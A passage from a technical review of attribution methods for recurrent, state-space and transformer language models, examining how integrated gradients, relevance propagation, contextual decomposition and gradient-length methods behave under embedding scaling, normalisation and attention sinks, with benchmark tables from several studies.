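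The same problem appeared with brain scans. Ismail and colleagues trained networks to recognise which task a person had performed, using scans that ended with a rest period. The rest period alone was not enough to identify the task better than chance, yet it contained more than 70% of the inputs that the LSTM's gradients ranked in the top tenth.

These experiments used plain gradients. Integrated gradients average gradients that fade in the same way, but completeness limits the resulting error. If an early word is the only one that changes the score, it must receive the whole change, however far back it is. When many words change the score, their shares can add up to the right total while recent words get too much of it. In the sentence about the airline, the first "ual" received the largest share even though six words stood between it and the prediction of the second, which is encouraging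 but is only one case over a short distance.

A distant word's small share may be correct, since an LSTM may have forgotten the word. Networks whose workings are known are needed to test whether attributions fade because the network forgets or because the method understates the influence of distant words.

### LSTMs built by hand

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built such networks by choosing all the weights instead of training them. The networks perfectly solve small puzzles about strings of symbols, and their design determines which symbols matter. Hao applied five attribution methods to them, including integrated gradients from a zero baseline.

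In the counting puzzle, the network classifies strings by whether they contain more a's than b's. Its cell state rises by a fixed amount for each a and falls by the same amount for each b. Integrated gradients correctly gave the a's positive shares and the b's negative ones.

A harder puzzle is to decide whether a string contains one of four pairs, such as an a followed at any distance by a b. Hao built two networks that answer correctly for every string. One keeps counts in its cell state. The other works as a finite-state machine, which clears its cell at every step and passes on only its current state and the latest symbol.

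To compare the methods, Hao repeatedly removed the highest-ranked symbol until no pair remained. The table shows the average percentage of the string removed, so lower is better.

| Method | Counting network | Finite-state network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Erasure | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |
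| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on one network and did hardly better than chance on the other, although both networks classify every real string the same way. Such networks can still respond differently to symbols scaled to half strength, and integrated gradients depend on those responses. The result is consistent with implementation invariance, which applies only to networks that give the same output for every input, including scaled ones.

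The third puzzle is to predict the bracket that closes an unfinished sequence such as "[([]". Integrated gradients were zero for every symbol. Hao attributes this failure to saturation, since the network multiplies its inputs by very large constants. More specifically, the numerical sum may have missed the change in the network's output. A function such as tanh(1000α) completes almost its whole rise before α = 0.003. A sum over 100 evenly spaced steps first samples the gradient at α = 0.01, where the curve is already flat, so it returns practically zero when the exact integral is 1. By completeness, the shares should add up to the difference between the bracket network's scores for the input and the baseline, so if those scores differ, comparing the difference with the sum of the shares would expose the error.

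Hand-built networks have gates that are almost fully open or closed, which is more extreme than in trained networks, so these failure rates do not apply directly to trained ones. But they show that a method that works on one LSTM can fail on another that makes the same predictions. Nobody knows in advance whether a trained network's computation resembles the counter or the finite-state machine.

Simple arithmetic is a milder test of trained networks. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) and a related chapter, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), use sequences that contain two numbers to add or subtract, so each number's correct contribution is known. The chapter reports that several methods passed the addition test, including erasure and the gradient multiplied by the input. Subtraction is harder because the network must keep track of which number came first. *Evaluating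 Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* calls such tasks a necessary but not sufficient test, and reports that erasure was unreliable, probably because the network had always been given two numbers in training and handled sequences with one missing poorly. Scaling a number to half strength could cause the same problem.

### Methods that follow the gates

Integrated gradients treats the network as a single function. Other methods use the LSTM's internal structure, and they differ mainly in how they divide credit between a gate and the signal it multiplies.

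Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score at each layer among the units that contributed to it. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) extended the method to LSTMs with a rule for products. The version described in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) gives all the credit for the product $i_t \odot g_t$ to the candidate $g_t$ and none to the input gate $i_t$.

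This makes the calculation fast, since it needs only one pass through the network, but it can overlook a word that mainly affects a gate. If "not" works by closing a gate on "good", the rule assigns relevance to "good" for whatever gets through and none to "not" for closing the gate. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* found that results on arithmetic became worse when the network had more memory cells. On Hao's bracket network, however, relevance propagation was the only method that gave reasonable results, highlighting the matching bracket when there was one.

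Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, proposed contextual decomposition, which measures what a phrase contributes on its own. It splits the hidden state at every step into two parts,

$$
h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t,
$$

where $\beta_t$ comes only from the phrase and $\gamma_t$ contains everything that involves other words. When a gate multiplies a signal, the method expands the product and sorts the resulting terms into these two parts. It must also divide the output of tanh and σ among their inputs, and it does so by averaging over the orders in which the inputs could arrive. For two inputs, the first one's part is

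$$
\tfrac12\bigl[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\bigr].
$$

With $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 2$, the two parts are about 0.40 and 0.60. Integrated gradients splits the same total in proportion to the inputs, giving 0.33 and 0.66. The averaging uses the idea behind the Shapley value, but applies it inside each unit instead of to the whole network.

Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on LSTMs that classify reviews as positive or negative. They first compared each method's attributions for single words with the coefficients of a simple linear model. On film reviews, the correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition, 0.72 for integrated gradients, 0.51 for erasure and 0.38 for the gradient multiplied by the embedding. On Yelp reviews, it was 0.52 for contextual decomposition and 0.47 for integrated gradients.

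The methods differed more on film reviews that contain a long phrase whose sentiment is opposite to the review's. The researchers measured how well each method separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, the gradient multiplied by the embedding scored 0.61, and integrated gradients scored only 0.33. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases.

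The comparison depends partly on what each method is meant to measure. In "used to be my favorite", the word "favorite" is positive on its own, and contextual decomposition is meant to detect that. In context, the word may well have helped the LSTM recognise a complaint, in which case a negative share from integrated gradients would be correct. The linear model's coefficients are also only a guess at what the LSTM had learned.

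Murdoch and colleagues also used a different setup from the 2016 one, with a sequence of full stops as the baseline. They chose it after long experiments and advice from the inventors of integrated gradients, but numerical problems still made the results unusable for about 6% of the Yelp reviews, none of which had more than 40 words. LSTMs can therefore cause practical trouble well before contexts reach hundreds of words.

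### Routes through the memory

*Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) keeps integrated gradients but splits each word's attribution among the routes it takes through the gates. This is possible because, by the chain rule, a gradient is the sum of contributions from all the routes between input and output. The attributions of the routes therefore add up to the attribution of the word.

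One study examined how a two-layer LSTM language model predicts "run" rather than "runs" after "the boys behind the tree". The score was the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect one. The baseline was the midpoint between the embeddings of the singular and plural noun, so that only grammatical number changed along the path.

One route carried the most positive attribution in every type of sentence. It enters the first layer's cell through the candidate, enters the second layer's cell the same way, and stays in that cell's state until the verb. When the verb directly followed the subject, there were 16 routes, and this one carried 47% of the positive attribution for singular subjects. In the longest sentences, which had more than 41,000 routes, it still carried 7% for singular subjects and 3% for plural ones. Two of the second layer's 650 units consistently carried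 the most attribution.

Lu and colleagues then checked whether the network depends on this route. They replaced the gates and candidates outside it with their average values and measured how often the model preferred the correct verb. For sentences like the one about the boys, the full model was 87% accurate. Accuracy was 70% with only the subject's main route and 51%, close to chance, with everything except that route. Removing the corresponding route from the other noun, "tree", raised accuracy to 93%.

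These results partly support sending credit through the candidate, at least for grammatical number. But the drop from 87% to 70% suggests that how the gates respond to particular words matters too. The number of routes grows exponentially with the length of the context, so the method suits short sentences best.

### State-space models

State-space models bring back a running summary of the text in a form that handles long sequences efficiently. The basic update is

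$$
h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t,
$$

starting from $h_0 = 0$. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are constant, this layer is linear, so multiplying all its inputs by α multiplies its outputs by α. Half strength really is half the evidence here. With zero inputs the state stays at zero, and even from another starting state a linear system cannot become chaotic.

Mamba, a widely used model of this type, computes $A$, $B$ and $C$ from the input at every step. Like an LSTM's gates, this lets the model keep or discard information selectively, but it also means that a weaker input changes how much the layer remembers. Each Mamba block then multiplies the result by another signal computed from the input. If both factors were proportional to α, their product would be proportional to α², so halving α would quarter the output.

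Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, found that these multiplications distort the gradient multiplied by the input. For a product of two linear signals, that method gives twice the correct total. Integrated gradients avoid this doubling because they average the gradient as the input is scaled by α from 0 to 1, and the slope of α², 2α, averages to 1 over that range. But they need many runs of the model, while MambaLRP needs one forward and one backward pass. MambaLRP treats $A$, $B$ and $C$ as constants when it computes the gradient, and it halves the credit that passes through the final multiplication.

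The researchers tested the methods on Mamba models trained to classify text. They removed words from most to least important, then in the opposite order, plotted the model's logit each time, and measured the gap between the two curves. A larger gap means a more faithful ranking, and random rankings score close to zero. On film reviews, MambaLRP scored 1.25 with a model of 1.4 billion parameters and 1.16 with one of 2.8 billion, while integrated gradients scored 0.22 and 0.32. MambaLRP was also ahead on every other combination of model and dataset, including one image model.

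Treating $A$, $B$ and $C$ as constants contributed most to this result. Without that step, the score on film reviews fell from 1.98 to 0.58 in one comparison. The step has the same theoretical drawback as ignoring the gates of an LSTM, because a word gets no credit for changing what the model remembers. In these tests, though, leaving out that credit produced better rankings than trying to measure it with gradients.

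Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also traced next-word predictions in a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, using documents of up to 8,192 tokens. Most of the important tokens were among the last few, but some were spread across the whole document. When the model gave 1972 as an album's release year, the method attributed the prediction to dates much earlier in the text. Fading gradients therefore don't necessarily hide distant words in every recurrent design, although this example used MambaLRP's modified gradients, not scaled embeddings.

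## What the same scaling does in a transformer

In an LSTM, halving the embeddings weakens the input to every gate. A transformer divides each word's vector by the vector's size before the first layer processes it, which undoes most of the halving. This changes the low end of the scaling curve and the gradients there.

### Attention, the residual stream and normalisation

A transformer keeps one vector for each token, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer computes an update and adds it to this vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, the original embedding remains part of the sum up to the output.

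Attention layers move information between tokens. Such a layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query of token $t$ with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the results into weights with a softmax, and adds up the values:

$$
\text{update}_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad a_{tj} = \frac{e^{\,q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{\,q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}},
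$$

where $d$ is the length of the query list. A final matrix then converts the result to the width of the stream. Between attention layers, feed-forward layers process each token's vector on its own.

Most current models normalise a vector before a layer reads it. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, give the formula for RMSNorm, a common version:

$$
N(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2/D + \varepsilon}} \odot g .
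$$

Here $D$ is the number of entries in the vector, $\lVert x\rVert$ is its length, and $g$ is a list of multipliers set in training. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. An older version, LayerNorm, also first subtracts the average of the entries from each one. Llama 2 applies RMSNorm before every attention and feed-forward layer and again before computing the logits, according to *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024).

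### A faint context that reads like a full one

If we leave out ε and $g$, an embedding of (3, 4) has a mean square of 12.5, whose square root is 3.54, so normalisation gives (0.85, 1.13). With α = 0.5, the embedding becomes (1.5, 2) and the divisor becomes 1.77, so the result is still (0.85, 1.13). Any α above zero cancels because it multiplies both the embedding and the divisor.

The first layer therefore computes nearly the same update from a faint context as from a full one. But the model adds that update to the vector as it was before normalisation. After the first layer, the stream contains

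$$
\alpha e + F_1(N(\alpha e)) \approx \alpha e + F_1(N(e)),
$$

where $F_1$ is the first layer. The direct path still carries the embedding at strength α, while the update is close to full strength.

Suppose the embedding and the update are equally long and at right angles. The embedding then accounts for half of the squared length of the stream at α = 1, 20% at α = 0.5, and about 1% at α = 0.1. At small α, the second layer receives the first layer's update for a word with almost none of the word's embedding, a combination that never occurs in ordinary text. The score can therefore keep changing over the whole range of α, even though the first layer's input hardly changes.

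Measurements suggest that the direct path soon becomes a small part of the stream. Shin (2026), in *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models*, measured vectors at the last token of each prompt in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. No embedding was longer than 1.11. In one model, the median vector length was 40.8 at the seventh layer and 547.3 at the 28th. In the other two, it was 19.0 and 28.1 at the 24th layer. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) also reports growth with depth in Llama 3 8B. *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?* (2026) reports average lengths in Qwen3-1.7B of about 3 for embeddings and 45 for the last layer. So the direct path matters mostly in the first few layers, although what those layers write affects everything after them.

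### The score at exactly zero

At α = 0 the scaling does not cancel, because normalising a zero vector gives a zero vector. The layers in Llama models multiply by matrices without adding biases, so a context of zero vectors stays at zero through the whole network and every logit is 0. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token, common or rare, then gets a probability of 1/32,000. This follows from the equations, provided the marker at the start of the text is also set to zero. The uniform baseline avoids a problem with the LSTM, where common targets may already have a noticeable probability at α = 0.

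Qwen2.5 is different because it adds biases to its queries and keys. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) reports that in seven first-layer attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) of the 7B model, the key biases have lengths between 109 and 467, while the part of the key that depends on the word has an average length of 7 to 10. With zeroed embeddings, these heads still have definite attention patterns, which depend on the tokens' positions.

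The effect of scaling also depends on where position information enters the model. Llama models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the embedding represents only the word. GPT-2 instead adds a position vector to each word's embedding. Scaling only the word's part leaves the position vector at full length, so normalisation no longer cancels α, and the word's contribution shrinks gradually relative to that of its position as α decreases.

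### Where the change happens

In a model like Llama, the first layer's input must go from nothing to almost full strength somewhere above α = 0. The formula for RMSNorm gives the location. Let $r = \lVert e\rVert/\sqrt{D}$, the typical size of one entry of the embedding. Then

$$
N(\alpha e) = \frac{\alpha r}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 r^2 + \varepsilon}} \cdot \frac{e}{r} \odot g .
$$

The first fraction rises from 0 towards 1 and reaches 0.71 when $\alpha = \sqrt{\varepsilon}/r$. Beyond this point, ε quickly stops mattering.

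Li and colleagues measured average embedding lengths in three current models. *Traveling Words* (2023) gives an average of 3.96 for an older model whose vectors have 768 entries. The usual settings of ε are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, which lead to these estimates:

| Model | Entries | Average length | α at the change, ε = 10⁻⁶ | α at the change, ε = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 1.09 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
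| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 1.38 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 768-entry model | 768 | 3.96 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

The lengths are measured, and the last two columns are calculated from them. The last row assumes that any position vector shrinks along with the word's embedding.

As α rises from 0, the embedding that enters the first layer grows gradually, with most of the growth at small α. With the larger ε, an average Llama 3.2 3B embedding enters at 30% of its usual size when α = 0.05, 79% when α = 0.2 and 96% when α = 0.5. With the smaller ε, the figures are 70%, 97% and nearly 100%.

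Individual tokens differ from the average. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, text embeddings range in length from about 0.3 to 1. The shortest would change at an α more than three times as high as the longest. So for part of the path, some words are close to full strength in the first layer while others are still weak, even though all have the same α.

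The final score may start to change at a much smaller α than the table indicates. When a vector is very small, the first normalisation multiplies it by up to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is 316 or 1,000 depending on ε. The first layer's update can therefore be far larger than the scaled embedding, and the second normalisation amplifies that update again.

### Steep sideways slopes and flat forward ones

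The gradient through a normalisation depends on the direction of the nudge. A sideways nudge of fixed size turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one, and the first layer reads almost nothing but the direction. At a tenth of the length, the same nudge has about ten times the effect. Formally, if $J(x)$ stands for the table of slopes of $N$ at $x$, and ε is zero, differentiating $N(\alpha x) = N(x)$ gives

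$$
J(\alpha e) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\, J(e).
$$

Gradients through the first normalisation grow like 1/α as α scales the context embeddings toward zero, until the constant ε limits the growth. For the average Llama 3.2 3B embedding, the gradients perpendicular to the embedding are about 6 or 20 times as large near α = 0 as at α = 1, depending on the value of ε.

Scaling up a word's embedding slightly only makes it longer, and normalisation removes the extra length, so the slope in this direction is almost zero except where α is small enough for ε to matter. Integrated gradients, in their usual form, depend on this slope, because they calculate a word's share by multiplying each entry of its embedding by the slope for that entry and adding up the products. Almost all of what a word contributes through the first layer's input must therefore come from small α.

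A sum over evenly spaced steps can miss the rise in the first layer's input. The table shows how much of that rise the sum recovers for the average Llama 3.2 3B embedding.

| Steps | Lowest α | Recovered, ε = 10⁻⁶ | Recovered, ε = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 7% | 41% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 52% | 84% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 90% | 97% |

These percentages describe a single normalisation. In a whole model, the direct path also contributes, and later normalisations add their own sharp changes. The usual completeness check would show the total error. Placing the steps closer together near zero would reduce this error, as would using a path that avoids faint embeddings, such as one that starts from a mask token.

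*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves the limiting case for LayerNorm by showing that the gradient multiplied by the input equals the centred input times $\varepsilon/s^3$, where $s$ is the divisor. So with a fixed number of steps and a zero baseline, the sum for integrated gradients tends to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, even though the exact integral equals the whole normalised vector by completeness.

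Gradient times embedding, taken at full strength, has the same weakness. Lengthening the average Llama 3.2 3B embedding by 1% increases the first layer's input by at most 0.025%, so nearly all of a word's signed score must come through the direct path.

Mehri and colleagues propose treating the divisor as a constant when computing gradients, so that a longer input vector again counts as a larger one. They make similar changes to the gated functions in feed-forward layers and to attention, where they let gradients pass only through the values. They tested the methods on an image transformer by deleting parts of a picture, starting with those ranked most important, and measuring how quickly accuracy fell. A faster fall gives a higher score. Averaged over four image collections, integrated gradients scored 36.6, the gradient multiplied by the input 37.0, and random order 26.9. The correction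 raised the score for the gradient multiplied by the input only to 38.1, but it raised a method that also collects attributions from every layer from 48.1 to 62.8. This is indirect evidence for text models, since image transformers typically add position vectors and biases that do not shrink when the picture is scaled down.

### Adding the products or taking their length

The steep sideways slopes matter if we combine the entries for a word's embedding by taking their length, but not if we sum them. Take the embedding (3, 4) again and suppose the score's gradient at full strength is (−4, 3), which is at right angles to it. Multiplying the two entry by entry gives (−12, 12), which has a sum of 0 and a length of about 17. At α = 0.1 the gradient is (−40, 30). Its products with the full embedding still add up to 0, but their length is now about 170.

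The signed sums that completeness requires therefore cancel the slopes that grow like 1/α, while lengths retain them. If a gradient grew exactly like 1/α and kept its direction, the smallest of 20 evenly spaced values of α would contribute 28% of the total, and the smallest four would contribute 58%.

### "Columbia" and the attention sink

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) introduces three attribution methods that score a token by the length of a gradient with respect to its embedding. Each method needs one backward pass and computes its gradients with the embeddings at full strength. The Semantic Scope uses the gradient of the target logit. The Fisher Scope replaces the logit with the direction in the final hidden state that most affects the whole set of next-token probabilities. The Temperature Scope replaces it with the length of the final hidden state, which controls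 how sharply the probabilities concentrate on a few tokens.

In one example, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model completes a description of a person with "liberal" or "conservative". Semantic Scope traced "liberal" mainly to the word "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South". When Liu and colleagues instead averaged the gradients along the path from zero embeddings, the earliest tokens received such large scores that they obscured the score for "Columbia".

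To find the reason, they plotted the length of each token's gradient at several values of α. Near α = 0.01, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first few tokens, falling roughly exponentially with position. At intermediate values, function words such as "and" often ranked highest. Near α = 1, the pattern matched Semantic Scope, as it must. The 1/α rule predicts the large gradients at low α, but the plots do not separate normalisation from other possible causes.

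Liu and colleagues attribute the concentration to the attention sink, the tendency of trained transformers to direct a large share of attention to the first token, whatever that token is. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the first token's internal vector was also unusually long in every model it examined from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2, Phi-3 and Qwen2 series. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) tried each token in a Llama model's vocabulary in the first position, and the great majority acquired long vectors there. So the effect depends more on being first than on which token is first, and it could plausibly survive when the embeddings contain little information.

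Evenly spread attention may add to this effect. When queries and keys are small, all the attention scores are close to zero, and softmax spreads the weights evenly. At α = 0.01, the first layer's scores for average Llama 3.2 3B embeddings would be at most 4% of their usual size. Even weights favour early tokens because every later token can attend to them. In a ten-token text with two such layers, ignoring the direct path, the first token supplies 29% of what reaches the last position and the tenth supplies 1%. More layers increase the imbalance. This would happen even in a model without a learned sink, and the plots of gradient length do not distinguish the two causes.

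Early tokens can also stand out at full strength. When Llama 3.2 continued a series of numbers from a random walk, Temperature Scope gave raised scores to the start of the series. Liu and colleagues again attribute this to the sink. In other examples, the Scopes identified sensible words. The prediction "truthful" depended most on "deceive" in an instruction, and in a translation from Dante's *Inferno*, "world" depended on "mondo".

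### Blanking tests on six models

Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on 1,000 passages from each of two kinds of text, because examples like "Columbia" do not show how often the path does harm. LAMBADA consists of story passages whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context. The other collection has German sentences from talks, each followed by its English translation, and the model predicts the last word of the translation.

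For each method, they replaced the highest-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct next token. They combined the three changes into one score. A more negative score means the prediction depended more on the tokens the method ranked highest. Their version of integrated gradients used 20 steps from α = 0.05 to 1. Both it and gradient times embedding used the length of the products.

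They then repeated the test, replacing the zero vectors with the embedding of a padding token and keeping the number of tokens the same. The table shows results for both versions, where IG stands for integrated gradients and G×E for gradient times embedding.

| Model and text | IG, zeros | G×E, zeros | IG, padding | G×E, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, LAMBADA | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.36 | −1.61 |
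| Llama 3.2 1B, translation | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.27 | −1.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.77 | −1.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, translation | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.70 | −1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | −1.71 | −1.72 | −2.06 | −2.06 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, translation | −1.36 | −1.35 | −2.08 | −2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.80 | −1.81 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.80 | −1.80 |
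| Gemma 3 1B, LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.56 | −0.81 | −0.80 |
| Gemma 3 1B, translation | −0.87 | −1.36 | −1.02 | −1.03 |
| Gemma 3 4B, LAMBADA | −1.50 | −1.70 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 3 4B, translation | −1.34 | −1.17 | −0.42 | −0.43 |

The standard errors are 0.03 or less. With zero vectors, random choices scored between −0.18 and −0.42, and integrated gradients always did better than random choices. However, integrated gradients took about 20 times as much computation as a single gradient and rarely outperformed it.

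The evidence against integrated gradients is strongest for Llama 3.2 3B. The main test should favour them if anything, because it blanks tokens with the same zero vectors they use as a baseline. They still did clearly worse, and on LAMBADA the gap grew from 0.43 to 0.55 with padding.

On Qwen2.5 the two methods tied in every setting, so faint embeddings do not always ruin the ranking. This may be because Qwen's biases keep its attention closer to normal when the embeddings are faint, but nobody has tested this explanation, and the published bias measurements are for the larger 7B model.

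The Gemma results depend heavily on whether the replacement is zero vectors or padding. With zero vectors, integrated gradients were far behind on the 1B model but had the best score on translation with the 4B model. With padding, both differences disappeared. Even random choices scored −0.63 and −0.85 for Gemma 3 1B with padding, so the test barely distinguishes good rankings from bad ones in that case. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma's design, in which five of every six attention layers attend only to nearby tokens, may affect gradient methods differently, but that would not explain why the results change with the replacement.

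The new methods did somewhat better than the older ones. In the zero-vector test, the best Scope beat the best older method by a statistically significant margin in 10 of the 12 combinations. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients won by 0.145 on Gemma 3 4B translation. Most margins were small. On Llama 3.2 3B and LAMBADA, for example, Fisher Scope scored −1.17 against −1.12 for gradient times embedding.

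Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope do not use the identity of the correct word, although the test measures that word's probability. Liu and colleagues infer that the tokens that affect the whole set of predictions are usually the ones a particular prediction depends on. Fisher Scope scored almost as well with one direction as with 256, even though that one direction accounted for only about 37% of the total sensitivity in Llama 3.2 1B.

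### A steering study with the opposite result

*GrAInS* found integrated gradients the most reliable of the methods it compared. It uses attribution to steer a model, which means changing the model's behaviour by adding vectors to its internal activations. For each of 50 examples, it finds the three tokens that most favour a preferred answer and the three that most favour a dispreferred one. It replaces each group with the baseline, records how the activations change, and combines the changes into one steering vector per layer.

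The comparison used Llama 3.1 8B and three sets of multiple-choice questions, on truthfulness, toxic language and faithfulness to a given text. Only the way of choosing tokens differed:

| Choice of tokens | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Faithfulness | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.4 | 60.9 | 70.9 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.1 | 58.3 | 71.1 | 58.2 |
| Plain gradients | 41.7 | 55.3 | 69.1 | 55.4 |
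| Random | 38.5 | 52.7 | 67.3 | 52.8 |
| No steering | 34.2 | 48.1 | 68.0 | 50.1 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many slightly altered copies of the full-strength input. It came within 1.6 points of integrated gradients and scored higher on faithfulness. Random tokens gave a gain of 2.7 points, so part of the improvement does not depend on attribution.

The two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues tested whether blanking a token lowers the probability of the next word in the same passage, while the steering study tested whether vectors built from 50 examples improve answers to new questions. A method could be mediocre at ranking tokens in a single passage and still choose tokens that are useful on average. *GrAInS* also includes a more direct check, in which removing the tokens with the most negative scores raised the preference for the good answer, and removing those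 with the most positive scores lowered it. But that check does not compare integrated gradients with other methods, and the steering comparison omits gradient times embedding, which matched or beat integrated gradients in most of Liu and colleagues' tests.

The two versions of integrated gradients also differ in ways that matter in a transformer. *GrAInS* adds up signed products, so the steep sideways slopes at low α largely cancel. It traces the difference between two answers' log-probabilities instead of one logit. It uses only five steps for text, so its lowest α is 0.2, above the region where Liu and colleagues saw gradients pile up on the first tokens. If Llama 3.1 8B resembles the 3B model in the estimates above, five steps also miss more than half of the rise in the first layer's input. With a zero baseline, the *GrAInS* scores would then be closer to an average of gradients at moderate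 and full strength than to the exact integral, which may be partly why they worked well.

Liu and colleagues started their benchmark at α = 0.05, so they did not sample the most extreme gradients in their own plots either. One could settle the matter by ranking the same tokens in the same Llama passages by signed sums and by lengths, with the path starting at α = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 in turn. If the sink is the cause, the ranking by lengths should improve as the starting α increases.

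## Changing the path: flat stretches, single words and routes through real words

Integrated gradients give every value of α the same weight. The Llama results suggest that this can cause errors at the low end of the path, where embeddings scaled close to zero seem to distort the ranking of tokens. In image networks, researchers have found more problems at the high end, where the curve is flat.

### The flat part of the curve

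Miglani and colleagues split the path at the value α* where the logit first completes 90% of its rise. They computed the attributions separately for the two parts:

$$
A_w = e_w \cdot \int_0^{\alpha^*} \nabla_w F(\alpha x)\, d\alpha \;+\; e_w \cdot \int_{\alpha^*}^1 \nabla_w F(\alpha x)\, d\alpha .
$$

This method is called split integrated gradients. By completeness, the attributions from the first part add up to 90% of the rise, and those from the second part add up to 10%.

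They tested this on 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The first two columns below compare the length of the list of pixel attributions from the flat part with the length of the list from the rising part. The other three columns come from the same kind of test as the Mamba comparison, but with pixels blacked out instead of words removed. A larger number in these columns means a more faithful ranking.

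| Network | Flat ÷ rising, split at 90% | Flat ÷ rising, split at 99% | Rising part only | Whole path | Flat part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 2.48 | 1.57 | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.157 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.77 | 1.05 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.088 |
| VGG-19 | 1.73 | 0.76 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.081 |

In Inception-v3, the flat part contributed about 2.5 times as much as the rising part. The attributions for the whole path were therefore closer to those from the flat part (a cosine similarity of 0.88, where 1 means the same direction) than to those from the rising part (0.63). Dropping the flat part improved the ranking in all three networks, by 11% to 17%. It also made the attributions more stable when the researchers added a little noise to the picture.

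A curve can be flat even where the gradients are large, if positive and negative terms cancel. For example, two words might each have the number 1 as their embedding. If the slopes for the two words are 1.2 and 0.8 on the first half of the path, the score rises by 1. If they are 2 and −2 on the second half, the score stays the same there.

| | First word | Second word | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising half | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
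| Flat half | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Whole path | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1 |

The completeness check cannot detect this, since the total is 1 with or without the flat half. The flat half correctly shows that, at full strength, weakening the second word slightly would raise the score. But it describes small adjustments around a finished prediction, and in the image tests those adjustments were a poor guide to which pixels the network needed.

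The LSTM's prediction of "than" shows little sign of the problem. At full strength, the largest gradient score was 0.0054. If the scores stayed about that size over the last half of the path, that half would add less than 0.003 to any word's share. The total share for "more" was 0.66.

The 90% rule also needs care with text. An LSTM curve that fluctuates may pass the 90% mark and fall again, so the part after α* is not necessarily flat. If the context lowers the target's probability, as it can for a common word, the curve meets the condition for α* at α = 0, and the part before α* is empty. Such targets would need the reverse inequality.

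### Weighting each point by the slope

Instead of cutting the path in two, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, multiply the gradient at each α by the slope of the scaling curve there:

$$
A_w^{\text{IDG}} = \int_0^1 \bigl(e_w \cdot \nabla_w F(\alpha x)\bigr)\, \frac{dS}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha .
$$

Where the curve is flat, the slope is zero and the gradients contribute nothing. In the two-word example, the slope is 2 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the words get 1.2 and 0.8, the same ratio as on the rising half alone.

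These attributions add up to 2, although the score rises by only 1. Walker and colleagues argue that their method keeps completeness for functions that never decrease, but summing their formula over the words gives the integral of the squared slope, which equals the rise only in special cases. Rescaling the attributions can correct the total, but they still lose linearity, because doubling the score quadruples them before rescaling.

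A falling curve causes a worse problem because its slope is negative, and multiplying by it reverses the signs. A word that lowers the score on that stretch then receives positive credit. This matters for curves that fluctuate, as the LSTM's did.

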